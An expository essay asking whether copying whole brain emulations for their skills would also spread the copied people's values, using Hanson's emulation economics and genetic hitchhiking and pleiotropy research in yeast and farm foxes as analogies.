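# Whole-mind copying in an economy of brain emulations: do values travel with selected skills?

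## How copying whole minds could spread values along with skills

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic method as scanning the structure of one brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The resulting software is called an emulation, though some writers call it an "upload" or "em".

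If emulations could do paid work, employers could fill jobs by copying a good worker instead of looking for another one. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that such an economy would change which human values are common. An employer who copies someone for a skill also copies that person's loyalties, tastes and moral convictions. What happens to those values over many rounds of copying is disputed.

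### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. They contrasted it with simulation, in which a model has only some of the original's properties. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write in the diarist's style and repeat her opinions. But if asked about a childhood event she never wrote about, it will most likely invent a memory, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of her brain. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

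This difference matters a good deal for values. A program that imitates a lawyer's contracts doesn't have to contain anything else about her. An emulation of the lawyer contains whatever in her brain makes her pray, as well as whatever made her write the contracts that way.

Nobody is close to copying a human mind. Zanichelli and colleagues report several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains. They also report that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. No method has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The economic argument therefore depends on technology that does not yet exist. Hanson's scenario also requires emulations to arrive before engineers can write software with human-level abilities from scratch.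 In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld thinks it plausible that such software will come first and that no era of emulations will follow.

Skills and values are linked because emulation copies a brain without requiring anyone to understand how it works. Hanson compared it to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, so long as she knows the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is how small units such as synapses and cells change state as they interact with their neighbours. A model that combines this knowledge with a map of one person's units, their states and their connections should act as that person does. Speaking to the journalist Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson contrasted porting with watching an old program, guessing how it works and writing a new one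 to match.

Sandberg and Bostrom also think it entirely possible that scientists could learn every component and interaction in a brain and still not see how these produce intelligence. Nobody would then know which parts make someone good at drafting contracts, so nobody could copy that skill without copying the rest of the mind. Hanson (2016) keeps this assumption in *The Age of Em*, allowing only a limited set of useful tweaks. One may call the resulting tie between all of a mind's traits whole-mind linkage. Because it depends on ignorance of how brains produce intelligence, it should weaken as scientists learn more.

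A poor scan is unlikely to preserve a person's skills while losing their values, if Hanson's 1994 guess is right. He thought a brain model that got something like the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong would probably go mad, which would not give an employer a good lawyer with different values.

### Why a few people could fill most jobs

Once a technician can read out the state of an emulated brain, she can write it into a second machine while the first keeps running. The two minds start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. A template is the scanned person, or the saved state of an emulation, from which copies are made. All the copies descended from one template form a lineage, which Hanson later called a "clan".

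Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer. She has no particular wish for more people like herself, but somebody offers to pay for a copy. She may well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages and starting wealth would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are far above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy starts in debt for its own hardware. Lawyers who reason this way keep making copies until pay falls close to the lowest wage that any one capable emulated lawyer will accept. This doesn't require many such lawyers, only too many for them to collude to keep wages up. A large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of the one who accepts the lowest wage.

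Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, reaches a similar result by considering the cost of hardware. Running another copy of a skilled emulation is profitable as long as it earns more than its computer costs to rent. More copies push wages down and computer rents up until the two meet. At that point, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for computers. Hanson's book roughly estimates that by the time 1,000 people have competing emulations and 1,000 useful tweaks exist, almost all wages lie within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its upkeep, and the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. These estimates come from economic reasoning, and there is no emulation economy to check them against. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes clans of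 billions or even trillions.

Training costs also favor making many copies of one mind. Suppose it costs $2 million to teach the lawyer a new branch of law. A firm that makes a million copies of the trained lawyer spends $2 per copy on that training, which a firm that trains its staff one at a time cannot match.

Hanson acknowledged that a large family of copies has less diversity of thought, which may hurt it in creative trades, and that new workers take time to learn jobs from their colleagues. Contract law was a convenient example because standardised workers can build a reputation more easily, which may give them an advantage there. Governments might also restrict copying, and Oesterheld tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson does.

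### What travels with the lawyer

Suppose an employer chooses the lawyer because she drafts quickly and leaves few loopholes, and runs a million copies of her. If she is also religious, loyal to her friends and dislikes working at weekends, the copies will have those traits too, even though the employer didn't ask for them. All three traits are values in Hanson's broad 1994 sense, which includes preferences, desires and moral convictions.

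Hanson assumed for simplicity that the original keeps her spouse, her job and other exclusive ties, while the copy has to form new ones. But her loyalty to her friends is in her brain, so every copy has it, and a million people care about the same dozen friends. Perhaps they transfer the feeling to new colleagues, or perhaps the friends are copied too, since Hanson expects in his book that employers will copy whole teams together.

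The general argument has four steps.

1. The unit that an employer copies is a whole mind. Nobody can order the drafting by itself.
2. Selection acts on what that mind produces. In one selection round, investors and employers copy templates or lineages in proportion to what they earn.
3. Every other trait of the mind spreads at the same rate as the skill. When the lawyer's lineage doubles, so does the number of workers who have her religion from her.
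4. This continues until something separates the traits: a rival with the same skill and other values, a change of heart after copying, or a direct change to the brain model.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the third step. If there are 1,000 templates with one worker each, and the lawyer's lineage grows 10 percent more per round than the others, her share of the workforce rises from 0.1 percent to just over half after about 73 rounds, because 1.1 to the 73rd power is a little over 1,000. If she alone held her religion at the start, its share rises equally, even though it contributed nothing to anyone's earnings. If 300 of the 1,000 templates held it, its share rises from 30 percent to about two thirds. If the best drafter had been an atheist, atheism would have spread in the same way.

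That calculation treats religion as having no effect on output. Such a value can spread only with its lineage, and which lineage that is depends on luck. Other values raise output and would spread even among people of equal skill. Hanson's 1994 examples include finding life worth living when it is hard, and not much minding that a copy made for a risky venture may soon end.

Values that lower output can spread too, such as the lawyer's dislike of weekend work. Suppose her drafting makes her 16 percent more productive than her rivals, and taking Saturdays off lowers the resulting output by 5 percent. She is still about 10 percent ahead, the figure used in the calculation above. Her dislike of weekend work therefore spreads along with her drafting skill for as long as no one else offers the same drafting and works Saturdays.

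Real values are hard to sort into these groups. Religion, for example, may not be neutral. Hanson's book lists it among the traits of productive people, along with intelligence and conscientiousness, but Oesterheld notes that the book also describes religious people as less innovative. Loyalty to friends might hold a team together, or it might lead the lawyer to go easy on a friend's contract. Oesterheld listed many values that emulations might have, partly to guess at the values of other civilisations, and thought that arguments of this sort should shift a probability by single percentage points at most. Which values become common also depends on the number of templates. If one lineage dominates, an accident of one woman's upbringing is enough to make a value common. With a thousand lineages, such accidents partly cancel out, and the values that productive people tend to share matter more.

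### An asexual kind of evolution

In 1994 Hanson described the process as Darwinian evolution, "this time asexual". A child of two parents may inherit one of its mother's traits without another, but a copy of the lawyer inherits all of the lawyer's traits. He added that copying passes on values far more reliably than bringing up a child does, and he counted generations by the number of times a mind had been copied.

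Shulman points out, however, that copies of a saved emulation share its motives, loyalties and dispositions only at first. He describes a remedy: using copies that consent to deletion after a limited time, so that fresh copies of the saved state can replace them before their values drift. Hanson thought that a member of a million-copy family would try all the harder to be different, including in its values. Both can be right, because a copy's values have more time to change the longer it runs. A copy that runs for twenty years may come to enjoy working on Saturdays, even though the saved template still dislikes it. But in his book, Hanson expects most emulations to be short-lived copies made for a single task, which would hardly have time to change in this way.

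In genetics, hitchhiking is when a trait with no advantage of its own spreads because it is in the same copied unit as a trait that has one. Pleiotropy is when one underlying cause affects several traits, as it would if a reverence for exact wording shaped both the lawyer's drafting and her faith. Hanson's essay and Shulman's paper discuss evolution and selection but use neither term. Applying the terms to emulations draws an analogy between genetics and the arguments in those two works, and whether it fits needs checking.

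There are three views of what follows from this picture. The first is that human values persist. Hanson argued in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that an economy built on copied human minds stays human-like through more doublings than one in which ordinary software takes the jobs first. The second, already present in his 1994 essay, is that competition selects for certain values by favoring the people who hold them, so the lawyer loses her place to someone who drafts as well and likes working on Saturdays. The third is that employers, or the emulations themselves, will alter minds until skills and values are no longer linked. Shulman warned that competition could force productive alterations to spread even when they risked changing values.

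## What genetic hitchhiking and pleiotropy are, and how far they apply to copied minds

The lawyer's faith may be a hitchhiker, copied only because it is in the same mind as her drafting skill. Or the two may be linked by pleiotropy, with her reverence for exact wording underlying both. While her lineage is growing, the two cases look the same because her faith spreads equally fast in both. They differ once an employer tries to get the drafting skill without the faith.

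### Hitchhiking and what limits it

Genes lie in rows along chromosomes, and a gene can come in several versions, called alleles. A mutation can create an allele that helps its carriers have more offspring. As that allele becomes common, so do the alleles that lay close to it on the chromosome where it arose, even if they do nothing useful. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) named this effect hitchhiking in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* and calculated how far it reaches.

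Recombination limits hitchhiking. In sexual species, paired chromosomes swap segments before a parent passes one on, which sometimes separates neighbouring alleles. The recombination rate, r, is the chance that two particular genes separate in one generation. It is 0.5 for genes on different chromosomes, which a parent passes on independently, and far lower for close neighbours.

Geneticists measure the tie between two alleles with a quantity called D. It is the share of chromosomes that carry both alleles, minus the share that would carry both if the alleles combined at random. Suppose 10 percent of chromosomes have a helpful allele, half of all chromosomes have a useless one, and every chromosome with the helpful allele also has the useless one. Chance alone would put both on 5 percent of chromosomes. The actual figure is 10 percent, so D is 0.05. If nothing but recombination is at work,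 D shrinks by a fraction r in each generation:

D(t) = D(0)(1 − r)^t

D falls by half in about 69 generations when r is 0.01, and in about 693 when r is 0.001. With exact copying, r is zero, so D stays at 0.05 and the lawyer's faith remains tied to her drafting skill however many times she is copied.

Maynard Smith and Haigh added selection to this picture. Their simplest model starts with one individual who has a new helpful mutation next to an allele, a. Elsewhere in the population, some chromosomes have a and others have a different allele, A, and neither allele affects survival. As the helpful mutation takes over, A can survive only if recombination moves it onto a chromosome that has the mutation. When A keeps only a small fraction of its original share, that fraction is roughly (r/s) × ln(N), where r is the recombination rate, s is the mutation's advantage and N is the population size.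 With a 1 percent advantage, a million individuals and a recombination rate of 0.0001, A keeps about 13 percent of its original share. At five times that recombination rate it keeps about half, but the formula would give 69 percent.

A larger advantage makes A rarer, because the mutation takes over sooner and recombination has less time to act. But when r is zero, A disappears completely, however small the advantage is. Likewise, contract lawyers of other faiths would eventually disappear if the lawyer's lead over her rivals lasted, whether it was 10 percent or a tenth of a percent. The size of the lead would only determine how long this took.

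In sexual species the effect is usually very local. Suppose a mutation has a 10 percent advantage and starts at a frequency of one in a million. Under the ordinary forms of inheritance that Maynard Smith and Haigh considered, a neighbouring allele falls to a tenth of its earlier share only if the recombination rate, r, is 0.00036 or less. Most of the genome is too far away for that. More distant genes can still become more or less common because of the genes they are inherited with, and *Genetic hitchhiking* (Barton, 2000) reviews the theory for both tight and loose linkage. *How does adaptation sweep through the genome* says that biologists can treat the entire genome of a microbe that does not exchange genes as linked. Whole-mind linkage is the same condition in an emulation.

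### Passengers in yeast

Baker's yeast can reproduce asexually for many generations. Each cell buds off a daughter with the same genes, apart from new mutations, so yeast is a reasonable laboratory model for a lineage of copies.

In *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) followed such yeast for 1,000 generations in a rich broth. Fourteen of the populations had about a million cells and 26 had about 100,000. The team sequenced a sample of each population roughly every 80 generations and found 1,020 mutations that reached about 10 percent or more of a population. Of these, 253 went on to spread to the whole population.

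The mutations usually spread in groups, which the team called cohorts. Those in a cohort affected unrelated functions but rose and fell together. Whether a mutation spread depended on how fast its whole cell line was growing, relative to the others, when the mutation first became detectable. Among lines that grew equally fast, useless mutations took over as often as useful ones. The argument about copied lawyers likewise assumes that a trait's spread depends on the success of the whole mind that carries it.

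Useful mutations still had an advantage, because they make a line grow faster. If mutations had struck genes at random, about two genes would have had three or more mutations across the 40 populations. Instead, 24 genes did, which suggests that many of the mutations in them were useful. About 37 percent of the mutations in those genes took over their populations, compared with 23 percent of other mutations that changed a protein. The advantage was smaller than one might expect because a useful mutation in a slow line usually died out.

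Lang and colleagues tested which mutations were beneficial in one simple case, a population where mutations in the genes GAS1 and ELO1 had already taken over and a third, in STE12, was about to. Cells from that time were 4.3 percent fitter than their ancestor. The team crossed three of these cell lines with the ancestor, which shuffled the mutations, and measured the fitness of 80 offspring. The GAS1 and STE12 mutations both raised fitness. The ELO1 mutation made no difference and had spread because it was in a cell with a helpful mutation. Comparing populations supported this: GAS1 was mutated in three populations and STE12 in nine, but ELO1 in only one.

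Nobody could cross the lawyer with her former self and sort through 80 offspring, but researchers could compare lineages. If successful contract lawyers from unrelated templates repeatedly turn out to be religious, luck becomes a poor explanation. If only one successful lineage is religious, its faith may well be a hitchhiker, like the ELO1 mutation.

Passengers can far outnumber helpful mutations. Buskirk, Peace and Lang (2017), in *Hitchhiking and epistasis give rise to cohort dynamics in adapting populations*, measured the effects of 116 mutations from 11 evolved yeast lines. Nearly 80 percent had no discernible effect on fitness, and in about a third of the cohorts (groups of mutations that spread together) the team could not identify any mutation driving the spread. *Improved use of a public good selects for the evolution of undifferentiated multicellularity* reports an experiment with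 a strain that gained about one mutation per cell division. The twelve evolved lines had 1,521 mutations, of which 80 were probable causes of their success. These ratios depend on how often yeast mutates, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of a successful person's values are passengers. They do show that a mutation's presence in a successful line is weak evidence that it helped, a point that Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016) make in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*. Likewise, finding a value among the richest clans in an emulation economy would be weak evidence that it helped make them rich.

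A trait with "no discernible effect" may still do slight harm. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* (Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues, 2024) reports growth rates, measured under microscopes, for tiny colonies of 70 yeast strains. The strains came from lines that had gathered mutations for 2,000 generations, largely sheltered from selection. The mutations' effects on growth were overwhelmingly harmful and mostly very small, averaging about 0.3 percent for one common type. A single loss of that size is easy to miss, but several can add up to a real disadvantage for a lineage. If the lawyer had a dozen habits that each reduced her output by 0.3 percent, together they would reduce it by about 3.5 percent, and her employer might not be able to identify any one of them.

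Sexual reproduction affects whether harmful mutations spread by hitchhiking. According to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a harmful mutation can take over an asexual population as long as the mutations it travels with are beneficial on balance. The evidence comes from an experiment with twelve asexual yeast populations and six sexual ones that experimenters made mate every 90 generations. Over about 1,000 generations, the sexual populations adapted significantly faster. Some clearly harmful mutations took over asexual populations. The experimenters found only one apparent case in the sexual populations, and that mutation, though harmful in the ancestral strain, turned out to be helpful in the evolved one.

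Mating in the yeast separated useful mutations from harmful ones and combined useful mutations that had arisen in different cells. Copying whole minds does neither. If the best drafter hates working on Saturdays and the second-best enjoys it, copying them cannot produce a worker with the first one's skill and the second one's liking for Saturday work.

### One cause behind two traits

Recombination cannot separate two traits that come from the same gene, because there is only one gene to move. People with albinism, for example, make little or no melanin, so they usually have pale skin. They usually have poor eyesight too, because the eye needs melanin to develop normally.

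Selecting for one trait therefore often shifts another, which breeders call a correlated response. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande gave the standard equation for it in 1979:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists the strength of direct selection on each trait, which is how much an individual's relative success rises with that trait when the others stay fixed. G is a table of the variation that parents pass on. Its diagonal holds each trait's variance, and its other entries are the covariances, which measure how much pairs of traits vary together.

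Take drafting skill and piety, on scales that give each a variance of 1, and suppose their covariance is 0.2. Employers select on skill with a strength of 0.5 and ignore piety. The equation then gives:

change in skill = 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5

change in piety = 0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.1

Piety rises a fifth as fast as skill even though no employer cares about it. If employers also selected weakly against piety, with a strength of 0.1, its average would not change, and skill would rise by 0.48 instead of 0.5.

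Copying changes what belongs in G. In sexually reproducing animals, the table covers only the genetic variation that reliably makes offspring resemble their parents. It leaves out what the parents learned and any benefits from a lucky combination of genes. A copied brain keeps all of this. Suppose pious people draft better only because religious schools teach grammar well. Breeding from the best drafters would not produce more pious offspring through that link, but an employer who copies the schools' graduates gets workers with both the grammar and the piety.

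The equation also describes averages, which are a poor guide when very few people are copied. Suppose employers copy only the best drafter out of 1,000 people, and both traits follow bell curves. She is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average in skill. With a covariance of 0.2, her expected piety is a fifth of that, or about 0.65 standard deviations above average. But piety varies almost as much among people with her level of skill as it does among everyone else, so she is more pious than average in only about three cases out of four. In the remaining cases, copying her makes contract lawyers less pious on average, even though piety tends to rise with skill in the population they came from.

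Two traits can covary because they share a cause or because their alleles currently happen to be on the same chromosomes, and the covariance alone doesn't show which. In a sexual population, recombination gradually breaks up the accidental associations but not the shared causes, so a link that lasts for many generations is probably not an accident. Under exact copying, an accidental link lasts as long as any other.

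### What the farm foxes leave open

A fox-breeding experiment shows how hard it can be to tell a shared cause from an accident, even in animals that reproduce sexually. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes in Siberia, choosing those that reacted most calmly to people. His tame foxes became known for floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, although he had selected only for behaviour. A popular explanation was that tameness and these features share a cause, perhaps in hormones or early development.

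Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged that account in 2020. They traced Belyaev's foxes back to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes long before the experiment, and argued that some of the supposed by-products of tameness were already present there. If a few founders have white patches, the patches can become common in a small breeding population through luck or hitchhiking, without sharing a cause with tameness. The two traits may still share a cause, but their appearance together in Belyaev's foxes is much weaker evidence for one than it first seemed.

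Emulations would have founders too, and those founders might be unusual. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many of the first might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, because scientists might more easily get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. If the successful lineages then turned out to be unusually attached to life, that attachment might make people work harder, or it might share a cause with ability. It might also be there because people with that attachment are the ones who sign up for cryonics. Comparing unrelated lineages, which worked for the yeast, would not help here, because they would all have the value for the same reason. A better test would compare the successful lineages with equally able people who had never wanted to be frozen.

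The answer matters to an employer who wants the lawyer's drafting without her faith. If her faith is a hitchhiker, the employer could in principle replace her with someone who drafts just as well without it. Removing the faith from her own mind would also leave her skill intact, if someone knew how to remove it without changing anything else. If her faith and her drafting skill both come from a reverence for exact wording, then removing the reverence damages both. A replacement who lacks it will draft worse unless her skill comes from something else.

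Even when a value and a skill share a cause, it may be possible to remove the value and keep the skill. The lawyer's reverence for wording made her religious partly because she grew up with scripture. A woman with the same reverence who grew up among atheist lawyers might draft as well without being religious. So a pleiotropic value cannot be removed without loss of skill if the change is to the shared cause itself. But a change further along, at the point where reverence for wording became reverence for a particular book, might not affect her drafting.

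### Where minds differ from genomes

A gene has a position on a chromosome, and biologists can estimate r by counting offspring, but nobody knows what would count as the position of a religion in a brain. The lawyer's faith may include childhood memories, feelings about her parents and a habit of close reading that she may also use whenever she drafts a contract. Part of her faith could then be a hitchhiker while another part shares a cause with her skill. Its effect on her work may also depend on the rest of her mind or on her coworkers, just as an occasional mutation in the mating yeast was harmful in one strain and helpful in another. Loyalty to friends might slow down a lawyer who works alone but be very useful in a team.

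Values are also partly learned. This would weaken the link between values and skills in ordinary inheritance, since children don't inherit what their parents learned, but not in copying. A conviction the lawyer picked up at forty passes to her copies as surely as anything she was born with. But her employer may have several saved states of her. If she converts in her third year as an emulation, the firm can go back to the state it saved in her second year and lose only what she has learned since.

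Copies keep learning after they are made. Hanson thought that once competition had selected the people with the most extreme values, further change would depend on how fast values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. This is closer to mutation than to recombination, because the new value comes from the copy's own experience rather than from another parent. As with mutation, small changes can add up. If 1 percent of the remaining believers in a lineage lost their faith in each round and none regained it, half would have lost it after about 69 rounds. But people don't change their minds at random, the way yeast mutates, so a million copies with the same job and the same grievances may all change in the same direction.

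The greatest difference is that people can teach each other. In one of the populations that Lang and colleagues studied, a line with a mutation in the gene SPC3 was losing to a rival with mutations in WHI2 and ROT2. It recovered somewhat when it gained another helpful mutation, and it won after its own copy of WHI2 mutated. The line could not acquire the rival's WHI2 mutation and had to depend on chance for one of its own, whereas an emulation who drafts badly can take lessons.

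Hanson expected emulations to make copies that intend to learn a trade if its wage is high enough to repay the cost of learning it and someone will lend the money. An employer who dislikes the lawyer's values could therefore pick somebody with more convenient ones, train her and spread the cost over all her copies. Teaching can separate skills from values, much as recombination separates linked genes, because someone who never had the lawyer's faith can learn the same drafting skills.

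How much this weakens the argument depends on what makes the best lawyer better than the rest. Teachers can pass on contract law, standard clauses and many practical techniques, but they have much less success teaching quickness, memory or the patience to reread a contract many times. Whole-mind linkage should therefore be strong for talents and weak for skills that can be taught. Employers can choose among many sets of values if every able emulation can reach nearly the same standard with training, but if the top lineage owes its lead to a rare talent, employers who copy it for that talent also copy its values.

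Teaching can also carry values along with skills. An apprentice who learns to draft from the lawyer may come to share her views on loopholes. Hanson considered more generally the ideas and values that spread between people who are not parent and child, which some writers call memes. He doubted that memes could resist selection for long. People differ in how readily they accept other people's values, and if that readiness is heritable, selection can act on it. He thought that reliable copying would make it even harder for memes to resist selection.

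This reply works best if openness to other people's values is separate from openness to their skills, which it may not be. A worker who learns a trade quickly from her colleagues may pick up their politics just as quickly, and a lineage that selection had made immune to new ideas might be slow to learn new work. Openness would then spread along with the skills it helps people acquire. Yeast has a rough parallel in mutator alleles, which raise the mutation rate and so make helpful mutations more likely. A mutator can then hitchhike with a mutation it helped to create. Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, saw one such allele rise in all their asexual populations of cells with two sets of chromosomes, in some cases spreading to nearly all the cells within 150 generations. It declined in the sexual populations, as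 theory predicts, but it also declined in asexual cells with one set of chromosomes. The allele directly reduced fitness by enough to explain its decline without recombination. Openness could be a similar disadvantage if it made workers easy to distract or to recruit.

Unlike experimenters with yeast, employers can also ask about a worker's values before making a million copies of her. An allele that disappears from a flask returns only if the same mutation happens again, but a lineage of copies that loses its market may survive as a saved file, and ordinary people with other values can still be scanned. Hanson also mentioned merging distinct copies and splitting off parts of minds, which would be closer to true recombination. He placed this at the end of the emulation era because it would require people to understand how a brain is organised at a high level. Until then, an employer who wants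 the lawyer's drafting skill in a different mind has to find a mind that already has it or teach it.

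## The view that whole-mind copying keeps human values in place

Employers have to accept the lawyer's values along with her drafting skill, and how long this lasts depends partly on how hard brains are to understand and change. Hanson thinks they are very hard to change, and his reasons make up most of the case for human values lasting in an emulation economy.

### Running a program without its source code

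Programmers write software in source code, which people can read. A compiler turns this into object code, which a computer can run but people find very hard to follow. A bank that has lost the source code of an old accounts program can keep running it for decades. But it can't easily change how the program handles overdrafts, because nobody knows which instructions deal with overdrafts or what else those instructions do.

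Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, described the human brain as "spaghetti object code". Programmers call code "spaghetti" when its parts are badly entangled. A firm that runs the lawyer as an emulation is in the same position as the bank. It has a complete working copy of her but doesn't know which connections to change to make her enjoy working on Saturdays.

Hanson had already argued in 1994 that if people understand brains poorly, they may add all sorts of equipment on the outside, but the person inside will keep much the same motives and abilities. He noted that evolution also largely preserved old, complex brain systems and added new ones around them. A firm could likewise give the lawyer a faster legal database without changing what she wants.

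An emulation gets its desires from the person scanned, whereas a programmer can choose the goals of ordinary software. Hanson told Horgan that emulations would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, including obsolete ones. The desire for children is one example. In 1994 Hanson thought that raising new children would usually be a poor investment when adults could be copied cheaply, but that the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. According to the summary of his book, demand for sex and lasting romantic relationships would also persist, although emulations don't need sex to reproduce.

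Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *How Does Brain Code Differ?* suggests why a brain should be harder to alter than most software. Programmers try to make software modular, so that changing one part doesn't force changes everywhere else. When they need a new function, they can write it separately and connect it to the existing program in a few places. Evolution could add new parts much less freely, because brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy, so new abilities often had to come from reorganising existing tissue. Hanson thinks this eventually produced a well-organised system whose parts are too interconnected to be very useful separately.

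If he is right, pleiotropy may be common in brains. The lawyer's patience with long contracts might depend on the same circuits as her patience with her friends, so even an engineer who found those circuits would have a good reason to leave them alone.

The post also says that brains cope with local damage better than ordinary software does, perhaps because they have more redundancy. This makes it harder to predict what an edit would do. A brain that still works after losing some cells might also keep working after an attempt to remove its owner's religion, but the religion might remain too if it doesn't depend on any one group of cells.

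Hanson's account relies heavily on comparing brains with software, and he proposed a way to test part of the account. If programs write less coherent code than people do, their code should be more modular, worse organised and harder to keep adapting. One reader replied that programmers already see this, since they rarely edit automatically generated code by hand and instead regenerate it when the database behind it changes. That fits Hanson's account of software, but it isn't evidence about brains.

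Hanson also warned against measuring progress in neuroscience by how much of the brain scientists can explain. The Overcoming Bias post *How Good 99% Brains?* distinguishes the resources that a part of a program uses from its number of lines of code, since a simple part can use a great deal of computing power. He suspected that brain volume is more like computing power than like lines of code, so the easiest quarter of the brain to understand might contain 1 percent or less of its "code". Scientists could learn how the lawyer recognises printed words, which takes a good deal of brain tissue, without learning why she objects to weekend work.

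Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal for building AI systems that people can understand, also treats brain emulations as opaque, calling them "big black boxes of weird computation". But any system is opaque if nobody has studied it closely.

### Could engineers build a generic brain?

Employers might not need to edit the lawyer if engineers could build a generic human mind, without any particular person's memories, and train it as a contract lawyer. Hanson argued about this with Rafal Smigrodzki in 2016 on the Extropy mailing list, a forum for discussing future technology.

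Hanson asked readers to imagine having dozens of old financial programs that do similar work, but having them only as object code. It would be very hard to work out from them how to write one generic financial program. He thought that, for the same reason, it would be hard to work out a generic brain from a collection of emulations.

Smigrodzki thought the comparison was misleading. Financial programs come in many languages and designs, whereas human brains are minor variations on one design. Neuroscientists would also know far more about brains by the time emulations existed. Most importantly, programmers write financial software in detail, but a brain organises itself using general principles and experience. He thought these principles were much smaller and simpler than the memories and other structures they produce. An engineer who knew the principles could build a generic mind without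 understanding everything in the lawyer's brain.

Hanson replied that old statistical programs, which do learn from data, would have the same problem. He also said that Smigrodzki didn't know whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, or whether a few principles would work without many other details.

Smigrodzki then pointed to brain-machine interfaces, which can move a limb by using a few hundred electrodes and some software to bypass large parts of the nervous system. He took this as evidence that engineers can already separate some brain functions. He expected that an emulation could eventually keep its most important memories and attitudes while clearing out what it no longer needed. Hanson answered that one example didn't show that brains are unusually modular, and that expecting them to be vastly easier to modify "just sounds like wishful thinking". He compared the task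 to refactoring, in which programmers reorganise old software to make it easier to change. Refactoring is difficult and often has limited success.

The limb example doesn't help much with values. Researchers can check whether an arm has moved as intended, but it's far less clear what signal would reveal the lawyer's loyalty to her friends. Hanson's reply is also weak, because brains could still be modular even if Smigrodzki doesn't know that they are.

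Hanson and Smigrodzki had disagreed about brain anatomy a few months earlier. Hanson wrote that even 100 megabytes of tangled object code could take a very long time to figure out. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, agreed that the midbrain and the structures below it are tangled and largely fixed by genes. But he thought the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was highly modular and probably learned in a fairly uniform way. Hanson answered that finding working substitutes for the difficult parts could take a long time, even if they are a small fraction of the brain. Smigrodzki replied that those parts matter little for intelligence, and guessed that as little as 9 kilobytes of genetic code might account for the jump from chimpanzee to human intelligence.

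Smigrodzki's picture would have different consequences for different values. If basic drives depend heavily on the older, tangled structures, engineers would find them hard to alter in an emulation. But someone building a new mind might copy only the cortex's method of learning and leave those drives out. The lawyer's religion is largely learned, so it would probably depend on the details that experience has added to her cortex. An engineer who knew how the cortex learns still wouldn't know which of those details make her religious, although that knowledge might help him train a mind that never becomes religious.

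Smigrodzki's point about the speed of research weakens Hanson's case more than the electrodes do. He had spent several years on a failed search for genes involved in wiring part of the brain. Altering a mouse and seeing what happened took from six months to a couple of years, while a programmer might see the first results of a change in five minutes. He estimated that the two differed in time and cost by a factor of about 10,000. He expected neuroscience to stay slow at least until researchers could put neural circuits into computers and experiment on them. Emulation would let them do this with a whole human brain. So even if Hanson is right that brains are extremely hard to understand, the first emulations might make them easier to understand.

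### A legacy measured in doublings

Hanson has another argument that could apply even if people eventually understand how brains work. In the Overcoming Bias post on human legacy, he asks the reader to imagine an older software engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. She should hope that Microsoft's systems remain dominant, because her work fits them. If customers move to Apple's or Google's systems, engineers there will redesign more from scratch and replace more of her choices. A young engineer with the same ambition might prefer the new systems, because he can still help shape them.

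Hanson thinks people today are like the older engineer, because our minds and institutions belong to an old framework that ordinary software may replace.

In one scenario, ordinary software improves until it replaces nearly all human workers. Its designers don't understand the brain well enough to borrow much from it. By the time they do, they may have invested too much in other designs to switch.

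In the other scenario, emulations arrive first and take most jobs. They are cheaper than human workers, so firms have less reason to replace human-like minds with ordinary software. Systems for trade, war and politics therefore suit human-like minds for longer.

By "longer", Hanson means through more doublings of the world economy and more technological change, which needn't mean more years. An economy that grows 3.5 percent a year takes about 20 years to double. In his book, Hanson expects an emulation economy to double every few weeks and suggests the era might last only a year or two. If it doubled monthly for two years, it would go through 24 doublings, which would take about 480 years at 3.5 percent growth. A critical Econlib article (2016) calls monthly doubling an extraordinary claim and says Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it requires. Even if each doubling took a year, human-like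 minds could still last through as many doublings.

In the same post, Hanson expects emulations to find useful ways to take apart and modify emulated brains, and to do this better than humans could have without them. He counts this as part of the human legacy, because software designers could then use more features of human minds. But the lawyer's values might not survive, because engineers could reuse the way she remembers clauses in a thousand other programs without including her concern for her friends.

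The Microsoft comparison has the same limitation. An engineer's file format may last for decades without spreading her views on privacy or religion. Hanson gives good reasons to expect human-like designs to last longer if emulations come first, but we need a further argument to show that human values would last with them. Whole-mind copying provides one, because copying a whole mind copies its values along with its design. This argument applies only until engineers begin to reuse parts of minds, because a design can then survive without the values that used to accompany it.

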